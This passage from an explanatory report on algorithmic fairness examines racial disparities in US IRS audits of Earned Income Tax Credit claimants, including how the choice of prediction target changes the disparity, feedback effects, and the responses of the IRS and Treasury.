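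The city announced in November 2023 that it was ending the pilot. A more accurate model can narrow several fairness gaps together, although the impossibility theorems rule out closing all of them at once. Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing one kind of unfairness always increases another is therefore too strong.

### US tax audits and the choice of what to predict

Of the four cases, the study of American tax audits has the strongest benchmark. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues analyzed about 148 million tax returns, 780,000 audits and nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024). The IRS does not record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's chance of being Black from names and neighborhoods. They calculated that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited.

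The gap was concentrated among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low-income workers. By the lower of the two main estimates, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Computers select nearly all of these audits without using race. Someone checking the selection system for bias by comparing claimants with the same data and score would therefore expect to find equal treatment.

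The random audits allowed the researchers to compare people who had underreported their taxes by the same amount, k. They used Bayes' rule:

P(audited | k, group) = P(k | audited, group) × P(audited | group) / P(k | group)

Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group, and 20% of those audited underreport by a certain amount. If random audits show that 10% of the whole group underreports by that amount, the audit rate among those people is 0.20 × 0.03 / 0.10, or 6%. Ordinary audits cannot provide the 10% figure, because the IRS chooses whom to examine. In the real data, Black claimants had higher audit rates than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

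The researchers then simulated several ways of choosing the same number of EITC audits. They ranked returns either by what an audit would find, which no agency can know in advance, or by what a model could predict.

| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
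| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all taxes | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all taxes | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The racial gap in audits reverses depending on what the model predicts. Black claimants were more likely to claim a child who did not meet the legal rules, an error that affects credits. Some other claimants hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the EITC. These taxpayers owed the largest amounts and were disproportionately non-Black, but a model that predicts only overclaimed credits gives them low priority.

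The medical cost score used spending as a stand-in for health, whereas overclaimed credits are something a tax agency actually wants to find. The IRS could also argue that EITC audits are cheap, since they cost about $23 on average, or $370 if the return had substantial business income. Elzayn and colleagues found that focusing on all underreported taxes would still bring in much more than the added cost of the audits, although the IRS might have to conduct fewer audits at first.

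The existing target does not fully explain the gap in audit rates. If the IRS detected credit overclaims perfectly, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.96. Black claimants were also audited more often than others with similar overclaims. Prediction errors are one likely reason. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimed child is related to the taxpayer, and these records more often lacked information about the father when the taxpayer was Black.

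Feedback from past audits may add to the problem. If a taxpayer does not answer an audit letter, the IRS generally disallows the credit, so the record can show an error that nobody confirmed. Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* explains that the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, which could steer it toward people who don't respond instead of people who made an error. Random audits would have the same weakness if the IRS treated a failure to respond as proof of an error.

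In September 2023 the IRS commissioner told the Senate Finance Committee that internal work had confirmed the study's general results. The agency promised substantially fewer mail audits of certain credits, reported a change in how the score used information on where children live, and announced two pilots of new selection methods (IRS 2023). Fewer EITC audits reduce the number of Black taxpayers under audit, but the ratio of Black to non-Black audit rates among claimants may not change.

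IRS officials also blamed dishonest tax preparers. Figures in the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) make this a weak explanation. Black taxpayers were 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those who used a high-risk preparer. Even if the IRS audited only clients of such preparers, and chose them at random, Black claimants would be audited about 1.4 times as often as others, rather than nearly three times as often. The committee could not establish whether the IRS's changes would fix the disparity. In May 2025, the Treasury's tax inspector general reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* that the IRS still had no results from its efforts.
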